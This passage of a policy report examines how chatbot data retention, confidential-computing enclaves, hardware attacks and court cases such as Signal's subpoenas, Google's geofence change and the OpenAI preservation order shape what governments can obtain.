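A limit on how long a company keeps chats protects users most when an investigation starts late. Suppose a suspect asked a chatbot about a fraudulent transfer on 10 January and the victim complained to police on 1 April. With a 30-day limit, the company would have erased the chat by 9 February. Detectives could still get the suspect's chats from March, but perhaps nothing about the transfer.

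The detectives can stop further losses with a preservation request. If they waited three weeks for the warrant without one, they would lose 210 of the 300 chats that existed when they started, although the suspect might have written another 210 in the meantime. A request does not cover future chats, so they would have to send a new one each month to capture them all. Six more requests would save about 1,800 more chats. A court might see such a series as an attempt at the forward-looking preservation that Judge Keith criticised in *Warshak*.

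Police can't recover a chat that OpenAI has already erased, but the company may take up to 30 days to erase a deleted chat or a Temporary Chat. Christakis (2026) writes in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* that preservation requests quietly defeat the delete button and temporary-chat settings, which is true during that period.

A limit on how long chats are kept may not cover saved memories or login records. But a one-month limit could still protect the user whose phrase appeared in the web-forum screenshot, because the company could search only the past month's conversations for that phrase, even with a judge's approval.

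### Inside a confidential-computing request

A confidential-computing server has a sealed area called a trusted execution environment, or enclave. The hardware isolates the enclave from the rest of the machine, including the operating system, and from the staff who run it. Before sending anything, the user's phone uses remote attestation to check that it has reached a real enclave running the advertised software.

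Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), last updated in October 2026, explains one such system in detail. Meta first used it for message summaries and writing help. In May 2026 it announced Incognito Chat, a text-only mode for talking to its Meta AI chatbot on the same system. A request works like this:

1. The phone obtains anonymous credentials, which show that the request comes from a genuine copy of WhatsApp but not whose copy it is.
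2. The phone connects through a relay that another company, Fastly, operates. The relay can see the phone's IP address but not the request, while Meta's gateway can see a request arrive but not the IP address.
3. Meta's systems choose a server without knowing who the user is. The server's processor signs a report containing a fingerprint of the software it has loaded and a fingerprint of a newly made encryption key.
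4. The phone checks that the signature traces back to the chip maker, AMD, and that the report includes a random number the phone has just sent, so that nobody can reuse an old report. It also checks that Cloudflare, another outside company, has recorded the software fingerprint in its log. If a check fails, the phone sends nothing.
5. The phone encrypts the prompt with a key that only the phone and the enclave hold.
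6. The enclave decrypts the prompt, runs the model and encrypts the reply.
7. The enclave discards the prompt and the reply. If the user asks a follow-up question, the phone sends the conversation so far again, because the server has kept nothing.

The public log guards against a company later replacing a sound enclave's software with a version that copies prompts. Phones would reject the new version unless its fingerprint appeared in the log, where researchers could notice it and ask for the code. Meta also gives each version an expiry date and issues a revocation list every three hours, which makes it harder to return to an old version with a known flaw.

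Christakis and Swire (2026), in *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats*, call this the closest available equivalent to end-to-end encryption for a service that has to compute on its servers. They explain that it is weaker because Incognito Chat depends on the hardware, the code inside the enclave and the independence of the relay. In ordinary WhatsApp messaging, nobody decrypts the message inside Meta's data centre, and users need not trust a chip maker or a relay.

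### How the four systems differ

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024, and Meta and Google followed with their own systems in 2025. Moxie Marlinspike, who created the Signal messenger, has built a chatbot called Confer.

| | Apple Private Cloud Compute | Meta Private Processing | Google Private AI Compute | Confer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main use | Heavier Apple Intelligence requests | WhatsApp AI features, including Incognito Chat | Pixel phone features such as Magic Cue and Recorder | Stand-alone chatbot |
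| What outsiders can inspect | Software images of every production version | Software, for eligible researchers, but not the models or system prompts | Fingerprints of the software, with wider inspection planned | Open-source code |
| Conversation history | Server deletes the data after replying | Phone holds it until the user leaves Incognito Chat | Server discards it when the session ends | Encrypted under a key on the user's device |

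Of the three companies, Apple lets outsiders see the most. It publishes its software images for anyone to examine, within 90 days of logging them, so a researcher may see an image's fingerprint before its code. It also describes its log as tamper-proof, meaning nobody can remove an entry undetected. Meta uses a simpler list that Cloudflare maintains, so its users depend more on Cloudflare's honesty.

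Google published less when it launched its system in November 2025. According to Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025), the phone verifies the first server it reaches, and that server then verifies the others. The servers rely on Google's internal reference values, and Google planned to allow outside inspection of the attestation evidence in later releases. Its system also covered a narrower set of uses. TechInformed's *Google launches Private AI Compute for cloud Gemini with on-device-level privacy* lists suggestions and recording summaries on Pixel phones among the early ones. The same protection may not apply to the ordinary Gemini chatbot.

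Confer combines an enclave with saved chat history. The user's device generates and stores the key that encrypts conversations, according to Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Signal’s founder is building a private chatbot*. Confer users can therefore return to old chats, unlike Incognito Chat users.

Apple originally ran Private Cloud Compute only on its own chips in its own data centres. In June 2026 it extended the system to Google's data centres, using Intel processors and Nvidia graphics chips, according to Help Net Security's *Apple extends Private Cloud Compute to third-party data centers*. The change adds companies that could receive a government demand, but Google shouldn't be able to read what passes through its machines. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* explains that Apple keeps control of the software and that the most sensitive components need attestation from at least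 two independent vendors. Apple planned to phase in the full protections during a preview that summer.

#### What auditors found

According to Christakis and Swire, an outside audit by the security firm Trail of Bits found 28 problems in Meta's system, eight of them serious. One could have let the software that manages a server's virtual machines read protected memory. Meta fixed all eight before launch. Another firm, NCC Group, spent 115 person-days on the message-summary service and confirmed from the source code that the service did not retain data.

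NCC Group also spent 100 person-days reviewing Google's system. The review excluded the AMD confidential-computing platform and the phone apps (NCC Group, 2025), so it did not test some of the parts the protection depends on. The auditors found that someone could use timing patterns in the relay to unmask users under certain conditions, according to The Hacker News' *Google Launches Private AI Compute* (2025). Google rated the risk as low because traffic from many users makes such patterns hard to pick out.

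### Attacks on the hardware

Three attacks on enclaves published in 2025, Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, require physical access to the server because the attacker taps the connection between the processor and its memory. Battering RAM and WireTap worked only on an older type of memory, while TEE.fail works on the type used in the latest Intel and AMD servers. SecurityWeek reports that TEE.fail also broke attestation for Nvidia's graphics chips, which relies on the processor's enclave.

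*New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier on Security, 2025) reports that the TEE.fail attacker must insert a small, cheap device between a memory chip and its slot and take control of the server's operating system. An attacker who does both can steal the keys that sign attestation reports. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* recounts how the researchers forged an Intel report that described nonsensical software and still passed at Intel's highest trust level. A phone that received such a report could send its prompt to a machine that was not running the approved software.

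Intel and AMD responded to TEE.fail by saying that their products aren't meant to prevent physical attacks, and AMD said it planned no fix. Updating the processor's internal code can't repair Intel's memory encryption either. According to The Hacker News' *New TEE.fail Side-Channel Attack* (2025), the researchers recommended software countermeasures, which would probably be expensive, and there was no evidence that anyone had used the attack outside the laboratory.

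A burglar would struggle to get the access these attacks need, but the company that owns the servers already has it. This matters for government access because an enclave is supposed to protect users even from the company. A court that ordered a provider to attack its own enclaves would be demanding much more than a search of stored files, but the attacks show that some of this work is technically possible.

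Apple and Meta limit the damage by making it hard to steer a particular person's requests to a compromised server. If an attacker controlled one server in a thousand and requests went to servers at random, there would be about a one-in-four chance that at least one of the Ohio suspect's 300 chats in a month reached a compromised server, counting one request per chat. The attacker would not know whose chat it was unless the text identified the person. An attack also can't recover conversations that the server has already discarded, so the detectives could not read last January's chats this way.

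Stolen keys may also be less useful against systems that accept only listed machines. Apple keeps a ledger of the Google hardware in its system, and Meta logs the identities of the servers it has authorised. An attacker who extracted a key from a server bought elsewhere should not be able to pass that server off as Apple's or Meta's.

The graphics chips that Meta describes also don't encrypt their own memory or the links between chips. Meta relies on the difficulty of tapping such fast connections, and was considering newer hardware that encrypts the links. Its threat model also excludes attacks in which the chip maker cooperates. InfoQ (2025) reports that a commenter on the technology forum Hacker News objected that a manufacturer holding the keys could share access voluntarily or under compulsion. Unmitigated Risk (2026), a blog whose author supports the technology, argues that the technology's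 record of vulnerabilities grows every year and that the infrastructure for checking attestations doesn't work at scale.

These weaknesses matter little in the Ohio case. Local detectives with a warrant would get no chats from a working enclave system, and they could not carry out a laboratory attack on Meta's data centre. An intelligence agency interested in the Lyon engineer has more money and expertise, but it would have to plan the attack before the engineer typed anything useful.

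### What the designs leave exposed

A company that can't read a user's chats still knows a good deal about that user. The Ohio suspect's WhatsApp account is tied to a phone number, and a paid subscription to another service would leave a payment record. Meta says WhatsApp can see that a user opened Incognito Chat, but not the questions or answers, according to ChatAI's *WhatsApp’s New Incognito Chat Lets Users Talk to AI Privately* (2026). Detectives could obtain such non-content records without breaking encryption.

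Timing can link people to requests too. NCC Group warned that the anonymity of Meta's relay depends on Meta and the relay operator not combining their information. A government could try to combine it by serving demands on both companies. If both had kept logs, an investigator might match a connection from a suspect's home at 9:14 p.m. with a request that reached Meta at the same moment. The match would suggest when the suspect used the chatbot, but it wouldn't reveal the conversation.

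#### Outside tools

A chatbot that consults other services has to send them some data. When Meta AI needs current information, the model inside the enclave writes a search query. The query passes in readable form through Meta's ordinary systems to a search company. Meta limits each query to 100 characters and each prompt to five queries, doesn't attach the user's identity, and lets users see the queries or switch the feature off. But if the suspect asks whether a named victim has complained publicly, the query may contain the victim's name.

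AI agents expose more user data because they act as well as search. If an agent sends an email or moves money, the email provider or bank will have its own record, however well the chatbot company protects the conversation. Investigators might learn more from those records than from the chat.

#### The user's own device

If the model runs on the device or the key is stored there, police who have unlocked the phone may get the entire history. Incognito Chat leaves less behind because the conversation disappears when the user exits. Meta offers reports, off by default, that let users export the prompts and replies that Private Processing handled. Privacy-minded users can use them to check the system, but police can also find an exported file.

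#### Orders to change the software

A government may also try to make a company change its system so that future chats become readable. *AI privilege and ChatGPT encryption* argues that a provider with no access to data can't be forced to disclose it, but could be forced to weaken the protection for later conversations. Cryptography Engineering explains that the British government can issue secret notices requiring a provider to alter its system. The US Justice Department sought similar help from Apple with the San Bernardino iPhone, but no appeals court decided whether it was entitled to that help.

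Confidential computing makes such an order harder to carry out secretly on a server. Phones would reject the altered software unless the company logged it, and researchers could notice the log entry. Anonymous routing would also prevent the company from giving the altered version only to the Ohio suspect, so the order would affect everyone who reached those servers.

The phone app is a weaker point, because the company that runs the service usually also writes the app that checks the server. An altered app could skip the check or send a second copy of each prompt outside the enclave. The server logs would not show this, so researchers would have to examine the app itself. If an order required a special version for one person, very few people would be able to notice it.

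Meta's system prompts, which tell the model how to behave, are another weakness. Meta logs their fingerprints, but outsiders can't read them. In theory, someone could rewrite the instructions so that the model put more of a conversation into its search queries. The limits would hold the leak to about 500 characters per prompt, and a user who looked at the queries could see it.

### Why companies want readable logs

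OpenAI, Anthropic and others could use confidential computing for more of their services. Anthropic has published a research design that keeps user data encrypted except while it is being processed. Adopting it widely would have drawbacks for the companies, however. Participants at the meeting that Abdalla summarises saw trade-offs between minimising data and keeping it to improve accuracy, personalisation and safety. Christakis, approaching the issue from the legal side, similarly concludes that the memory, logging and connected tools that make a chatbot useful also make its records easier to preserve, search and disclose.

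#### Model improvement and personalisation

Companies use conversations to learn which answers are wrong, which questions confuse a model and how people try to misuse it. Meta does not train its models on the data in its enclaves. Christakis and Swire expect it to rely instead on public and licensed text, Facebook and Instagram posts, synthetic data, and conversations that users choose to report. They also mention federated learning, in which devices compute improvements locally and send back only combined results. These sources may be adequate for general ability, but they are a slower way to learn how people use a new feature.

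Incognito Chat does not personalise between sessions, so someone who uses a chatbot to manage a long illness would have to explain their medical history again each time. In Meta's system, the phone already resends earlier messages within a conversation, which suggests a partial solution. An app could store a longer memory on the phone and send the relevant parts to the enclave, so that the company never held a readable copy. Police who seized the phone might then find the memory.

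#### Abuse detection

The most serious objection is that a company unable to read a conversation can't report a dangerous user. If Darren Zhou, the Florida man whom OpenAI reported to the FBI, had typed his plans into Incognito Chat, Meta would not have known. According to Crowell & Moring's *The Next Saga in the End-to-End Encryption Debate*, a state attorney general has made a related complaint in a lawsuit against Meta, alleging that WhatsApp's encryption limited the company's ability to act on reports of abuse.

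Some moderation can take place inside the enclave. Meta's model can refuse a request for bomb-making instructions, and separate classifiers can block a reply the model would otherwise have given. The system can also direct a suicidal user to a helpline or temporarily block someone who keeps trying to get round its rules. Christakis and Swire point out that these tools still miss ambiguous requests, role-play that conceals real intent and manipulation spread over many messages. Companies that keep readable logs have the same difficulty, but their staff can review a conversation afterwards, learn from it and call the police.

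Meta has designed the system so that staff can't infer a classifier's decision even from the amount of data passing between components. It could instead let a classifier inside the enclave send an alert when a user seems about to kill someone. An alert channel would save some lives if it worked well, but it would also let readable information leave the enclave. A government could then demand alerts about other subjects, such as plans for a protest, and Meta could no longer say it had no way to detect them.

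A company that can read its users' logs may still not call the police, as OpenAI's handling of Jesse Van Rootselaar's account showed. Outsiders also can't judge how often monitoring prevents violence, because OpenAI publishes the number of its referrals but not their outcomes.

Companies may have a legal incentive to see less of what their users say. Several lawsuits against chatbot companies depend on what the company knew or should have known about a dangerous user. Christakis and Swire note that thorough monitoring gives plaintiffs more evidence, while a company using enclaves has little record of what users discussed. They expect courts and regulators to focus instead on how the company designed its classifiers and the model's refusals, since plaintiffs could still argue that it should have done more.

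In May 2026, Meta ended optional end-to-end encryption for Instagram direct messages in the same week that it announced Incognito Chat. Meta said few people had used the option, while some outside observers suspected pressure from police and child-safety groups. Christakis and Swire interpret the two decisions as a possible strategy to keep strong privacy on WhatsApp and allow more moderation on Instagram, where strangers are more likely to meet.

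They also argue that police lose less from encryption than they often claim, because they can still draw on extensive location records, device data and cloud backups. That is persuasive for the Ohio suspect, since fraud usually leaves bank transfers, emails and login times, but less so for a case like Zhou's, in which police had no reason to look for any records before the company's report.

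## What happened when protective designs met legal demands

Signal, the encrypted messaging app, is the clearest test of a protective design because it publishes the legal demands it receives along with its replies. Signal's *Government Requests* lists eight demands published between October 2016 and November 2026, seven from American authorities and one from Luxembourg. Google, Microsoft, Apple and OpenAI are harder cases, in which the company changed its design, kept a key, relied on deletion or faced a government that objected to the design itself.

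### Signal's two dates

Signal can tell investigators whether a phone number has an account, when the user created it and the date it last connected to Signal's servers. Signal encrypts messages, calls, contacts, groups and profile names so that the company can't read them, and it keeps no log of who messaged whom.

In the first half of 2016, Signal's developer, then called Open Whisper Systems, received the first subpoena it later published. The FBI wanted information about two phone numbers for a grand jury in Virginia. One number had no account, and for the other the company supplied the dates the account was created and last connected to Signal's servers. According to The Intercept's *Subpoena to Encrypted App Provider Highlights Overbroad FBI Requests for Information* (2016), other messaging services routinely kept users' IP addresses, contact lists and records of whom they messaged,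 and often the messages too.

| Published | What authorities sought | What Signal produced |
|---|---|---|
| October 2016 | Records for two phone numbers | Dates for one account |
| October 2021 (a California case) | Name, address, correspondence, contacts, groups and call records | The same two dates |
| November 2021 (Luxembourg) | The account with a particular profile name | Nothing |
| March 2026 | Dates for 37 phone numbers | Dates for six accounts |
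| November 2026 | All account information for four phone numbers | Dates for one account |

The Luxembourg request resembles the problem of the unidentified chatbot user, because the authorities had a user-chosen name and wanted the account behind it. Signal's lawyers at the ACLU, Kaufman and Granick (2021), replied that the company had no access to users' profiles and so had no records to give. A company that stored profile names in readable form could have searched for a match.

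By 2025, some prosecutors had evidently learned what Signal keeps. A federal grand jury subpoena in Washington, DC, covered 37 numbers but asked only for the two dates Signal keeps for each account. Signal (2026) reported that seven of the numbers had no account and that it had nothing within the requested period for another 24. It supplied dates for the remaining six. Signal keeps only the latest connection date, so opening the app today overwrites the record of having opened it last month, which may explain why it had nothing for those 24 numbers.

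The next subpoena from the same court, issued on 5 October 2026, was less well tailored. Prosecutors gave Signal three days to provide "all customer or subscriber account information" on four phone numbers. According to anoni.net's *Machine-checked proofs for Signal's one-to-one chats* (2026), the standard instructions also asked for images of cheques and deposit slips, so Signal concluded that they were meant for banks. The ACLU answered the next day. Three of the numbers had no account, and Signal gave the creation time and last connection date for the fourth.

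Those dates can still help an investigator by showing, for example, that a suspect joined Signal the day after a robbery, or that an account was still active after its owner claimed to have lost the phone. If a number has no account, detectives can stop looking for Signal messages under it. But the dates can't show whom a user contacted or what they said.

Secrecy limits what outsiders can conclude from the eight demands, because Signal may have received others that it still can't mention. No gag order came with the October 2026 subpoena, so Signal published it within a month. A gag order on the 37-number subpoena barred the company from revealing it for a year, until the ACLU persuaded the court in late 2025 to allow a redacted version. In one of the 2021 cases, judges extended a gag order four times on a demand that had produced two timestamps.

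These replies concern Signal's servers, but there is also evidence about its encryption. In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced that AI agents had written computer-checked proofs about libsignal, the code that encrypts Signal's messages. The proofs establish, among other things, that an attacker who controls the network and the servers can't read one-to-one chats if the underlying cryptographic functions work as specified. They don't cover group chats, key generation or Signal's server software. They also don't protect users if police have their unlocked phone or if the person they are messaging lets police read the conversation.

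Telegram, by contrast, doesn't encrypt ordinary chats end to end and holds the keys to them, so its popularity and reputation for privacy don't limit what it can hand over. *Here's What Telegram Giving Data to the U.S. Government Looks Like* (Cox, 2026) describes court records that include a letter in which Telegram shared user data with American authorities after a court order.

### Google's location history

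Google once held the largest store of precise location data available to American police, but it moved the records to where Google itself could no longer access them. The number of geofence warrants that Google received rose from 982 in 2018 to 8,396 a year later, and reached 11,554 in 2020, according to Techdirt's *Google Report Shows 'Reverse Warrants' Are Swiftly Becoming Law Enforcement's Go-To Investigative* (2021). State and local agencies sent 96% of them. By 2020, geofence warrants made up over a quarter of Google's American warrants, according to The Markup's *Thousands of Geofence Warrants Appear to Be Missing* (2021).

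Police could ask who had been near a crime because Google kept the Location History of every user who had switched the feature on. In December 2023 Google announced that it would store this data on users' phones instead. According to EFF, Google would also delete the history after three months by default, rather than 18, and encrypt any backup so that Google couldn't read it.

The change took about a year and a half to complete. In its brief to the Supreme Court in *Chatrie v. United States*, Google (2026) said that by July 2025 it had deleted all the Location History on its servers or moved it to users' devices. It could therefore no longer use that data to answer geofence warrants, which demand the movements of everyone in an area.

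Google's lawyers made that statement to a court, which gives it more weight than a promise in a company blog post. Some privacy groups had reason to be wary of Google's promises. In 2022 Google said it would delete records of visits to sensitive places such as abortion clinics. EPIC's *Google's Location Data Policy Update* describes a January 2024 complaint to the Federal Trade Commission in which EPIC and another group, Accountable Tech, accused Google of not doing so. Deleting data from a company's servers depends on the company doing it consistently, but if the data is stored only on users' phones, Google has no copy to delete.

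#### What happened to the warrants

It is much harder to establish how many geofence warrants Google has received since the change. The yearly counts it published in 2021 cover only 2018 to 2020, ending three years before the announcement. State records can't easily fill the gap. The Markup found that thousands of geofence warrants appeared to be missing from a California Justice Department database meant to make such searches public.

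Google was also refusing some warrants before it changed the design. Since 2022 it has objected to more than 3,000 geofence warrants on constitutional grounds, usually by writing to the police to say it would not comply with the warrant as drafted. In over 2,500 of those cases the police never replied. Most of the others ended in an agreement to narrow or withdraw the warrant, and Google took the rest to court.

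One of the disputed warrants covered seven areas of Albuquerque, New Mexico, totalling 489 acres. It would have exposed more than 3,000 users, including over a thousand people at a funeral service at the Islamic Center of New Mexico. The main suspect wasn't among them, because he had never turned Location History on. Police withdrew the warrant after Google asked a court to cancel it, and Google produced no data. A judge cancelled another warrant, which covered 25 square miles around Vail and Aspen, Colorado, including nearly 80 hotels.

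Because of these objections, a fall in successful warrants after 2022 could not be attributed entirely to the new design. But the objections probably account for only a small part of any fall. If police had kept sending warrants at the 2020 rate, 3,000 objections over three years would amount to fewer than one for every ten warrants. The design change applied to every warrant, including narrow ones that Google would have had no grounds to refuse.

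Court rulings may also have led police to stop asking Google for geofence data. The trial judge in Chatrie's case found the warrant unconstitutional in 2022, and the Fifth Circuit ruled against all geofence warrants in 2024. A detective in Texas might have stopped because of these rulings or because of Google's engineering change. The Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS holds that cell phone user has reasonable expectation of privacy* (2026) suggested that the practical effect of *Chatrie* might be minimal because Google no longer holds the data. If so, Google's 2023 engineering decision did more to end the best-known form of geofence search than the Supreme Court's 2026 ruling.

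The Court's ruling still matters for other companies, and for older cases in which Google has already handed over data, as The Record's *Google urges Supreme Court to strike down geofence warrants as unconstitutional* noted. Resch's *Beyond Geofence Warrants* argues that police can run the same kind of search in other ways, including tower dumps, in which a phone company lists every device that connected to a cell tower, and location data bought from brokers. It also points to searches based on keywords and AI prompts. Moving Google users' location logs to their phones does not change what phone companies hold. A chatbot company that keeps readable conversations on its servers is able to hand them over to police, as Google was with location logs before 2023.

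### Microsoft's recovery keys

Microsoft's BitLocker encrypts the disk of a Windows computer so that a thief who removes the disk can't read it. Windows sets up this encryption automatically on many new machines. When the owner signs in with a Microsoft account, Windows also saves a 48-digit recovery key to that account in case the owner gets locked out, and Microsoft can read that key.

In January 2026 *Forbes* reported that Microsoft had given the FBI the recovery keys to three laptops in response to a warrant. Agents in Guam had seized the laptops while investigating an alleged fraud on a pandemic unemployment programme, but couldn't get past the encryption. Microsoft told *Forbes* that it receives about 20 such requests a year and often can't help because the owner hasn't stored a key with it.

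Nobody had to break the encryption. Agents needed both the laptop and the recovery key, so Microsoft's copy of the key would be useless without the laptop. But the key opens the whole disk, including tax records, family photographs and any saved chatbot conversations that have nothing to do with the alleged fraud. When a warrant covers an online account, the company can limit its search to the dates and types of data that the judge approved. Once a disk is open, it is up to the investigators to stay within the limits.

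An owner can keep the key on paper or a USB stick instead. Someone who loses the key may lose everything on the computer, so Microsoft offers to hold a copy. A chatbot company that encrypted its users' saved chats would face the same choice about whether to keep a spare key in case a user forgets a password. If it kept one, it could also use that key to comply with a warrant.

### Notifications that pass through Apple and Google

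An app may protect messages well and still generate records at another company. When a message arrives, the app's server usually sends a notification through Apple's service for iPhones or Google's for most Android phones. To deliver it, Apple or Google uses a push token, a code that identifies one app on one device, and can link that token to the Apple or Google account signed in on the phone.

An investigator can first ask the app company for the token connected with a username, then ask Apple or Google whose account goes with that token. Police can thus get an email address that the user gave that company years ago, even if the app never asked for the user's name.

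TeleGuard is a messaging app that promotes itself as collecting no user data. *The Washington Post* reported in February 2024 that a foreign police officer had obtained a suspect's push token from the company and passed it to the FBI. Google then gave the FBI the email addresses linked to the token, and agents traced one to a man in Toledo, Ohio, whom they accused of sexually exploiting children. The *Post* found more than 130 warrants and court orders in which American investigators had sought push data.

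The practice had become public only two months earlier, in December 2023, when Senator Ron Wyden told the Justice Department that foreign governments were demanding these records from Apple and Google, and that the companies had said they couldn't discuss it. Apple confirmed that the federal government had forbidden it to share the information, and said it would add such requests to its transparency reports. It also stopped accepting subpoenas for push records and began requiring a judge's order or warrant, as Google already did.

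Apple's new rule made the records harder to get but didn't stop Apple or Google from holding them. App developers can reduce what a notification reveals. Signal's, for example, contains no message text and only prompts the phone to fetch the encrypted message. The link between token and account remains, because Apple or Google needs it to reach the right phone. A chatbot that sends an alert when a long task finishes would create the same link, even if its model ran inside a sealed enclave that the chatbot's company couldn't read.

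### Deleted chats in *The New York Times* case

For about four and a half months in 2025, a civil lawsuit stopped OpenAI from erasing most users' deleted chats on its usual 30-day schedule.

*The New York Times* and other news publishers wanted to examine ChatGPT's replies for copied articles and feared that people who had used it to get around a paywall were especially likely to delete the evidence. Users could normally expect a deleted conversation to be erased within 30 days, but on 13 May 2025 Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to keep deleted conversations until she decided otherwise.

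OpenAI said the order covered users of ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, and business customers who used its API. It did not cover Enterprise and Edu customers, or API customers with a zero-retention contract. The order's effect depended heavily on what OpenAI already stored. OpenAI had no logs to preserve for zero-retention customers, but for up to 30 days it kept the logs of consumers who relied on the delete button.

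OpenAI objected that the order forced it to break its promises to users. One ChatGPT user asked to join the case, arguing that the order amounted to mass surveillance. Wang refused, pointing out that her order required a company to keep evidence for a lawsuit and did not give the government access to it. The district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld her order on 26 June.

The order did change what police could obtain, although Wang's distinction is correct. The SCA lets an officer with a warrant demand whatever a provider holds, with no exception for data held only because of someone else's lawsuit. OpenAI stored the preserved chats separately and let only a small legal and security team access them. Those limits would not have defeated a warrant for the Ohio suspect's deleted conversations, though no public record indicates that any government obtained chats this way.

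Wang ended the obligation in October, after the two sides agreed to terms. OpenAI no longer had to preserve chats deleted after 26 September 2025. It still had to keep the logs it had already saved, such as chats users had deleted in May, and to continue preserving chats from accounts linked to certain web domains that the publishers had identified.

#### The sample of 20 million chats

The publishers also wanted to read some of the logs. They had asked for 120 million conversations, and OpenAI had proposed a sample of 20 million. OpenAI then offered to search the sample and produce only the conversations relevant to the publishers' claims. It said that more than 99.99% of the chats had nothing to do with the case.

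Wang ordered OpenAI on 7 November 2025 to produce the whole sample after removing identifying details. She refused to reconsider in December, and Stein upheld her decision on 5 January 2026. Both judges relied on that removal and on a protective order that limited access to the chats and their use. OpenAI was concerned that users often identify themselves in what they write. Software can strip out a name or a phone number, but it may miss a rare illness and a small employer that together point to one person.

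The sample ran from December 2022 to November 2024, so OpenAI had kept these chats long before Wang told it to preserve anything. The two orders exposed users for different reasons. The preservation order overrode deletion, while the order for the sample reached chats that users had left in their accounts, which OpenAI could read and therefore could be made to copy. Encrypting saved chats with keys that only users held would have prevented the disclosure of the sample and made the copies kept under the preservation order unreadable.

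### Britain's order to Apple

In all of these cases, a government or litigant demanded whatever the company could produce under its existing design. The British government went further and objected to the design itself.

Apple normally holds the encryption keys to iPhone backups, so it can read them and hand them over under a warrant. In late 2022 it introduced Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting that extends end-to-end encryption to backups, photos, notes and files in iCloud, its online storage service. When a user turns it on, Apple no longer has the keys to that data, but it still holds the keys to iCloud email, contacts and calendars.

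In January 2025 the British government secretly served Apple with a technical capability notice, an order under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 that requires a company to be able to provide data when the authorities ask for it. The law forbids recipients from revealing these notices, but *The Washington Post* disclosed this one on 7 February and reported that the government wanted to be able to retrieve the encrypted data of any Apple user in the world.

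Apple withdrew Advanced Data Protection in the United Kingdom rather than build a way into it. From 21 February, new users there couldn't turn it on, and Apple said existing users would eventually have to turn it off. Apple couldn't do that for them because it didn't have their keys. It kept its British business, whereas Lavabit's founder had closed his whole email service rather than continue providing access to it.

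Apple also challenged the notice at the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance. The government wanted to keep even the existence of the case secret. On 7 April 2025 the tribunal refused and disclosed that Apple had brought a claim over such a notice, but it did not publish the notice itself.

American officials objected to Britain gaining the power to read Americans' backups. They had some leverage because Britain relies on its CLOUD Act agreement to send orders directly to American companies, and that agreement does not allow British authorities to target Americans. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the Director of National Intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for a back door into Americans' data.

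In October the *Financial Times* reported that the Home Office had issued a new notice in September, this time covering only British users' backups. Apple said that it still couldn't offer Advanced Data Protection in the United Kingdom and that it had never built a back door and never would. The American intervention therefore seems to have narrowed whom the order covered without settling whether Britain may forbid a company to encrypt data so that the company itself can't read it.

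After its refusal, Apple went back to holding the keys to backups for new users in Britain, though it didn't weaken its encryption for anybody else. This gave the Home Office much of what it wanted from those users without Apple writing any special software, because an ordinary demand for a backup would now produce readable data. Authorities in other countries could benefit too. An American warrant for a British user's iCloud backup could yield data that Apple couldn't have read if the user had been allowed to turn the protection on.

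The case also shows a weakness in arguing that compliance is technically impossible. A company can fully answer a warrant for stored data by saying that it cannot produce the data, as Signal's replies show, but that answer does not satisfy a law requiring the company to be able to produce it. A similar notice to a company running a chatbot in sealed hardware could leave it with the same options as Apple, which were to alter the system, withdraw it from the country or fight in a tribunal that sits largely in secret.

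### Whether protective designs reduce demands

A company's published reply to a legal demand is strong evidence of what user data the company could produce on that day. Signal's replies are particularly strong evidence because they span ten years, different courts and several kinds of legal process, and because a false statement to a grand jury or a judge would carry serious penalties. They don't show what another app could produce, even if it advertises the same kind of encryption.

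Signal's record doesn't suggest that police stop asking for data once they learn that a company has little. A published subpoena from 2016 listed two phone numbers, while the one issued in 2025 listed 37, and two grand jury subpoenas from the same court became public within eight months of each other. Signal attributes the rise to investigators increasingly asking for the few items it does collect. Growth in its user base, a particular investigation in Washington, or the ACLU's success in getting documents unsealed could also explain it.

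A fall in demands would be just as ambiguous. A police department might send Google fewer warrants because Google no longer holds the location data, because a judge has ruled against the practice, or because a broker sells something similar. Separating these causes would require yearly counts from before and after a design change, and counts of the same type of demand at companies that kept their old design. Google has published such counts only for the years before its change. OpenAI and Anthropic publish totals but have made no comparable change to their main chatbots, so their figures can't yet show the effect of one.

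## Evidence on the benefits and harms of government access

How much the public loses from protective designs depends on what governments achieve with the data they do get. Intelligence agencies publish more figures on this than police do, and most of those figures concern Section 702, the power to target foreigners abroad without individual court orders.

### The case for Section 702

Supporters of the Section 702 programme argue that terrorists, spies and hackers abroad use American services, and that collecting their messages from the companies is faster and more productive than any alternative. A government booklet, *Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act*, lists how much of the intelligence agencies' output drew on the programme in 2025. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), an independent federal body that reviews counterterrorism programmes, adds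 figures from the CIA and the FBI in its *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026).

| Output | Share drawing on Section 702 |
|---|---|
| NSA intelligence reports, 2025 | 24% |
| Articles in the President's Daily Brief, 2025 | 63% |
| Articles in the CIA's daily World Intelligence Review, 2025 | 62% |
| Synthetic-drug disruptions that the CIA enabled, 2025 | More than 90% |
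| CIA successes against the spread of advanced weapons, as reported in March 2025 | 70% |
| FBI technical reporting on cyber threats, second half of fiscal 2025 | 95% |

PCLOB's staff also describe cases in which Section 702 information was useful. It helped foreign police arrest people planning an ISIS-inspired attack on a concert in Europe. It revealed that Iranian hackers had researched a former senior American official, whom the FBI then warned, and that Chinese hackers were trying to break into a US transport hub. American diplomats used it to prepare for hostage negotiations.

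These cases make it hard to argue that the programme is useless, and few of its critics do. The percentages are less informative than they look, because a report counts towards the NSA figure whether Section 702 supplied the crucial message or a minor detail. The agencies also chose the examples, and the details needed to check them are classified.

The figures don't show whether agencies could have obtained the same intelligence another way. A known ISIS member would probably meet the probable-cause test for an individual FISA order, but a chemical supplier or the Lyon engineer might not. The number of targets is also an obstacle to using individual orders, since the government had more than 500 Section 702 targets in 2025 for every target of an individual order. For some targets, though, the NSA could tap networks abroad or ask an allied agency.

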